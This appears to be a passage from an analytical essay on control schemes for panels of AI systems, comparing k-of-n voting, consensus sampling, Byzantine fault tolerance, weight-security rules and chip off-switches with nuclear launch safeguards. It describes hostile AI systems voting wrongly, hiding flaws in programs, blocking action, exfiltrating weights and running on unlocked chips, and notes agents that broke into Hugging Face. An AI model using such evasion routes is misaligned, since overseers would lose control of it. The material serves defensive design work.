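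This narrows the choice of threshold. If up to f of the n systems may be hostile, the threshold k must be higher than f, or they could act on their own. It must also be no higher than n − f, or they could prevent action by refusing to vote:

f < k ≤ n − f.

With five systems, of which up to two are hostile, only k = 3 satisfies both conditions. The next table shows how a three-vote rule performs if hostile systems always vote for wrongful actions and never for needed ones, while the others err independently.

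| Hostile systems | Wrongful action | Missed action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,700 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 34 | 27% |

Two hostile systems can't disable the laboratory by themselves, but they can if one honest system mistakenly agrees. The designer should therefore treat the rule as a way to limit the damage until someone finds and replaces the hostile systems.

### Agreeing on the plan

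A vote settles whether to act, but one of the systems still has to write the program that shuts the laboratory down. It could hide something in the program, as in Yudkowsky's example of a checker that approves a dangerous design. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that some hidden messages and security flaws are provably impossible to detect by inspecting the output, even for a superintelligent inspector. They propose comparing how likely each model would have been to write the same thing:

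1. The procedure picks one of the models at random and has it write a candidate answer.
2. It calculates the probability that each model would have produced exactly that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all of them. The designer sets s to the number of models assumed to be safe.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After R rounds without an accepted answer, it abstains.

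Suppose a hostile system writes a program with a hidden flaw. It had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing that program, and the other four systems each had a 1 in a billion chance. With s set to three, the procedure accepts the program about once in 200,000 times. An ordinary program that all five were about equally likely to write would nearly always pass.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and three safe models that each have a 1 in a million risk, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the other two models do. Nobody needs to know which models are safe or to define "unsafe" in advance.

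The procedure often gives no answer. If a single round has a 30% chance of producing an accepted answer, all ten rounds fail about 3% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all fail about 90% of the time. Even two harmless language models may rarely write the same long text, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. For a shutdown program, the method would probably work best if the systems chose from a short list of standard steps. The guarantee fails if all the models are unsafe.

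### What silence means

Kalai and colleagues count abstaining as safe by definition. That makes sense for a chatbot, which does little harm by declining to answer, but a protective panel that abstains may let a pathogen out.

Nuclear designers made different choices about what should happen when no signal arrives. A PAL keeps a weapon locked until it receives a code. In the early Minuteman design, a missile that lost the signal from its launch center became ready to accept a launch command. Under the one-vote timer, silence from other crews counted as consent.

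Suppose two of the five AI systems don't answer before the deadline. The designer could count their silence in several ways:

- *As a refusal.* The three remaining systems must all vote to act, so the panel misses 27% of real emergencies.
- *As an absence.* A majority of the systems that answer decides, so two votes are enough. The panel misses only 2.8%, and a wrongful action happens about once in 3,400 cases if errors are independent.
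- *As consent.* One more vote is enough to act.

It seems safest to count a system's silence as a refusal and to spend money on backup links so that silence is rare. If silent systems were counted as absent, an attacker who controlled one system and cut off the other four would control the panel. Counting silence as consent would be worse, because an attacker could disable the laboratory by cutting off three systems, without any system voting for it.

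The Minuteman timers are a poor guide here. A whole squadron's launch centers would probably fall silent only in a nuclear attack, so prolonged silence was some evidence of war. An AI system may fall silent because of a power cut, a bad software update or deliberate sabotage. An officer told Wiese that nobody could hack into the missile complex because it was "off the grid", but a panel that gathers evidence about laboratories can't be so isolated.

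Silence can also mean that the process has failed and should start again. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) borrow methods that let a group of computers agree even if some send false messages. In one method, a leader proposes an action and the others check it. If they don't agree by a deadline, they treat the leader as faulty and replace it. In the laboratory case, one faulty leader could then delay the panel's decision but not prevent it.

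### Whether one system may block

Under a three-vote rule, no single system can stop the other four. deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five decision modules, four of which identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. They present this as a success, which it is if the object is a bag. But braking for a bag does little harm and hitting a person may kill them, so it might be safer for the car to brake if even one module identifies a person.

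One system might likewise have learned that the suspected laboratory makes vaccines. It should be able to hold up the action, but a right to block could easily paralyze the panel. If every system that didn't vote to act counted as blocking, the panel would need unanimity and would miss 41% of real emergencies. The designer can instead distinguish between withholding a vote and raising an objection with a stated reason. If each system raises a mistaken objection in only 1% of emergencies, at least one would do so in 4.9% of them.

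A hostile system could object every time. Kalai and colleagues found the same weakness in their method, where a single hostile model can force the procedure to abstain at the strictest setting (s = 1). The builders of Minuteman guarded against this by letting a second launch command override an inhibit command.

A panel could also remove a system that often disagrees with the others. The Space Shuttle ran four computers in step, which could exclude by vote any one that disagreed, and had a fifth, independent computer as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt suggest isolating or restarting an AI module that the others consistently outvote. That makes sense for a broken module, but if the panel's members share blind spots, the one that is often outvoted may be the only independent one. People should probably examine why it disagrees before removing it.

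### Who can override an objection

Letting the other four systems override an objection, as other Minuteman crews can, would defeat the purpose of allowing objections. An objection matters most when something has fooled the other four, and then they would all vote to override it. A Minuteman crew that blocks a launch is usually questioning whether an order exists, which other crews can check against their own copy of the message. An AI system that objects is questioning the evidence itself, so someone with access to other evidence should judge the objection.

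An objection could therefore delay the action while people examine it. RAND recommends a similar delay in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how companies could protect their most powerful models. At the second-highest of its five security levels, a company would wait at least 24 hours before adopting a change to the software that controls access to a model, so that several people could see it and block it. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

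A day may be too long if the laboratory is about to release a pathogen within hours. The designer has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the objection in time. The Air Force's Fletcher committee insisted that no single officer should be able to block a Minuteman launch permanently. Following that principle would mean letting the objection lapse, which is harder to justify when the panel might be wrong about another country's laboratory.

 

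Votes should also expire once an objection blocks them. If they stayed valid, the panel could have the same flaw as the 1961 Minuteman design, in which an inhibited launch command left the missiles primed. Three systems might vote to shut down a laboratory and be blocked by an objection. The laboratory would then shut down as soon as someone withdrew the objection, even if new evidence had cleared the laboratory in the meantime.

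### Where the lock sits

If each of the five systems can disable the laboratory by itself, any one of them can break the voting rule. deVadoss and Artzt build the check into the equipment that acts, so that a robot, for example, carries out a command only after enough modules have approved it. The panel's shutdown tool could work the same way and ignore any command without three valid signatures.

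Without such a tool, the systems have to count the votes among themselves, which is harder. Two groups of three out of five may have only one member in common. If that member lies, it can tell one group that the panel chose to shut the laboratory down and the other that it chose to wait, and each group will think it has three votes. Two groups of four always share at least three members, so one liar can't create two conflicting majorities. deVadoss and Artzt therefore suggest requiring four of five modules to agree to withstand one faulty module. In general, these methods need at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars, so withstanding two would take seven.

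A tool that counts the votes avoids this problem, but it also becomes a target, much like the decoders in the Minuteman silos.

A more basic problem with the nuclear comparison is that an AI system that is good at attacking computers may not need the official shutdown tool, whereas someone who can't unlock a warhead has no other way to cause a nuclear explosion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke in without anyone's permission. A lock on the tool would restrain a system that followed the rules or lacked the skill to get around them. To restrain a more capable system, the lock would have to control the AI system itself.

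### Locks on models and chips

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. RAND applies something like the two-person rule to the weights. At its third security level, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the check. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. At the fourth level, the company screens people with direct access under a program comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program. At the fifth, nobody may interact with the system alone.

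A limit on each person doesn't necessarily limit a group. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the secure environment. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, but 50 researchers working together would need 20 months. RAND's stricter example caps the total at 1% of the weights a year, so the same group would need a century. The difference between the two limits would matter more if the "researchers" were copies of one AI system.

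RAND also deals with backups that hide failures. It asks for two independent layers of security at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Testers attack each layer separately, and a failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. If nuclear inspectors had tested each check at Minot this way, they might have noticed that the storage crew was cutting its check short.

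These rules protect a model from theft and tampering, but they resemble the Minuteman enable code more than a PAL, because RAND's guards and approvals would not restrict the use of a stolen copy of the weights. The closest equivalent to a PAL would be storing the weights only inside tamper-resistant hardware that can run the model but never output the weights. RAND knew of no existing example in 2024. It also warned that such hardware would not prevent abuse of the model through its permitted connections, which a protective AI system would use to do its work.

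Some of the knowledge behind a model can't be locked up. A follow-up RAND report notes that companies can keep weights on a few secure servers, but that insights about how to build models also exist in documents and people's heads and can leak through conversation.

Chips are easier to lock because nobody can copy them like a file. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data:

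1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner.
2. An outside authorizer signs a license for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a design flaw shared by all the blocks could defeat them all at once, so he suggests building several different designs into each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

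These chips stop working unless their licenses are renewed. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown, shielded place. He suggests licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. The protective panel could therefore keep running for days after people concluded it had gone wrong and refused to renew its licenses. Shorter licenses would let people stop the panel sooner but would also make it easier for an enemy to disable. An enemy might not have to wait for a license to expire, because a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever it loses power. Cutting both the power and the connection would stop the panel until someone delivered new licenses.

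| | PAL | Shared approval for weights | Chip lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it controls | The warhead | Stored copies of the model | The chips that run the model |
| Whose consent it needs | Whoever holds the code | Several company employees | An outside authorizer |
| If no consent comes | The weapon stays locked | Nobody can make new copies, but a running model keeps running | The chips stop when their allowance runs out |
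| How to get around it | Defeat the lock, given time and tools | Steal one copy and run it elsewhere | Run a copy on chips without locks |

The last row shows the chip lock's main weakness. Petrie expects locked chips to take years to design and make, and longer to replace older ones. Until then, a stolen or escaped model could run on the chips already in use. His basic design also can't tell what a chip is computing, though he suggests that later versions could issue licenses for particular models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes other ways to control how chips are used, such as limiting how many can be connected together and verifying where they are.

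### Who holds the outside code

Minuteman crews depend on codes from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command, according to Wiese, so neither the crews nor their immediate commanders can supply their own. The lock is useful only if the codes are really kept from them. Before Rivet Save, crews could enable their missiles without outside help.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggests that an AI chip's license could come from its manufacturer or a regulator. A manufacturer might not want to shut off an important customer, and a regulator may answer to the same government that runs the panel. Petrie proposes another k-of-n rule, in which several independent parties would have to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that nobody could steal one key and issue unlimited licenses. The parties could be regulators or countries that have joined an agreement. If any two of three key-holders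 can sign, and each has a 10% chance of being out of reach, they will fail to issue a license 2.8% of the time. Destroying all the keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places.

RAND would accept the opposite risk for a company's most sensitive models. At its highest security level, a lost key means the data are lost forever, and security takes priority even if the system stops working. That is reasonable when theft is the main danger. But a protective AI system also has to be available, so its owner would face the always/never dilemma again.

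A human official could hold one of the keys to the panel's shutdown tool. If the official independently caught nine out of ten wrongful proposals, the three-vote rule with shared errors would lead to a wrongful action in about one case in 9,900 instead of one in 990. But an official who approved whatever the five systems recommended would add no protection. The main advantage of an official is access to other evidence. He or she could telephone the laboratory's director, send an inspector or ask another government, and so catch a forged report that had fooled all five systems.

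The official might also be out of reach. If the chance of this were 10%, the panel would miss 11% of real emergencies instead of 0.9%, even if the official approved every needed action when reached. Two substitutes, called in a fixed order, would bring the figure back to about 1%. The same remedy applies to a second key held by an official in Washington, and it has the same weakness if one person can dismiss the official and both substitutes.

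If two rival governments shared the panel, each might want a key and proof that the other was following the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose chips with a built-in processor that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They think such chips would be most distinctively useful in international agreements. The British could watch an American officer turn the key to a Thor missile, but nobody can see what a chip is computing, so adversaries would need another way to check.

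### Who answers for a joint decision

If the panel shuts down a vaccine factory, each system can point out that it cast only one vote. Naumov and Tao (2025) analyze this problem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, using the Minuteman two-person rule as an example. They define a person as responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have guaranteed a different one. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

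In their version, the president decides whether to order a launch, and two officers then decide whether to turn their keys. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. Nobody is responsible if the missiles aren't launched, because no officer could have guaranteed a launch alone, and neither could the president, since an officer might have refused.

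Naumov and Tao note that a launch also needs a second crew but think this doesn't affect the analysis. It does, because any two of the five crews can launch. If one officer refuses, the other four crews can still launch the missiles, so no officer could have prevented the launch alone. Under their definition, only the president would be responsible for it.

The same reasoning applies to the panel if all five systems vote at once:

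| Votes needed out of five | Responsible if the panel acts | Responsible if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody | All five |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5 | All five | Nobody |

With a three-vote rule, no single system can guarantee either outcome, so there is always a gap in responsibility. Even where the table lists all five, this gives the public little basis for holding anyone accountable. Naumov and Tao mention a separate debate about whether AI systems can bear moral responsibility.

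"Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making" proves that a yes-or-no decision process in which everyone can see earlier choices always leaves someone individually responsible for the outcome only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a process, however it unfolds, at some point one participant can guarantee either outcome. For example, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the other way.

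An official who can only approve or reject the panel's proposals would be responsible for every shutdown and every rejection, but not for an emergency in which the panel proposed nothing. To be responsible for those emergencies too, the official would need the power to shut down a laboratory without the panel. The agreement rule would then bind the AI systems but not the official, much as Minuteman's launch votes bind the crews but not the president.

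An official may also lack the knowledge that responsibility seems to require. Naumov and Tao discuss a man who must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other, but it would be strange to blame him. An official always knows how to stop a shutdown, and so can be held responsible for whether one happened. But if the official can't tell whether the laboratory is dangerous, it would be similarly strange to blame him or her for failing to prevent a disaster.

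The proof applies only to decisions with two possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao show that with three, a process can avoid gaps without letting anyone choose freely among all the outcomes. Suppose, for example, that the options are to shut the laboratory down, send inspectors or do nothing. The panel could select two of these, and the official would then pick one. The official could always have avoided the chosen outcome by picking the other, but could not order a shutdown that the panel had not offered. A hostile panel could still abuse this arrangement by always leaving out the option of doing nothing.
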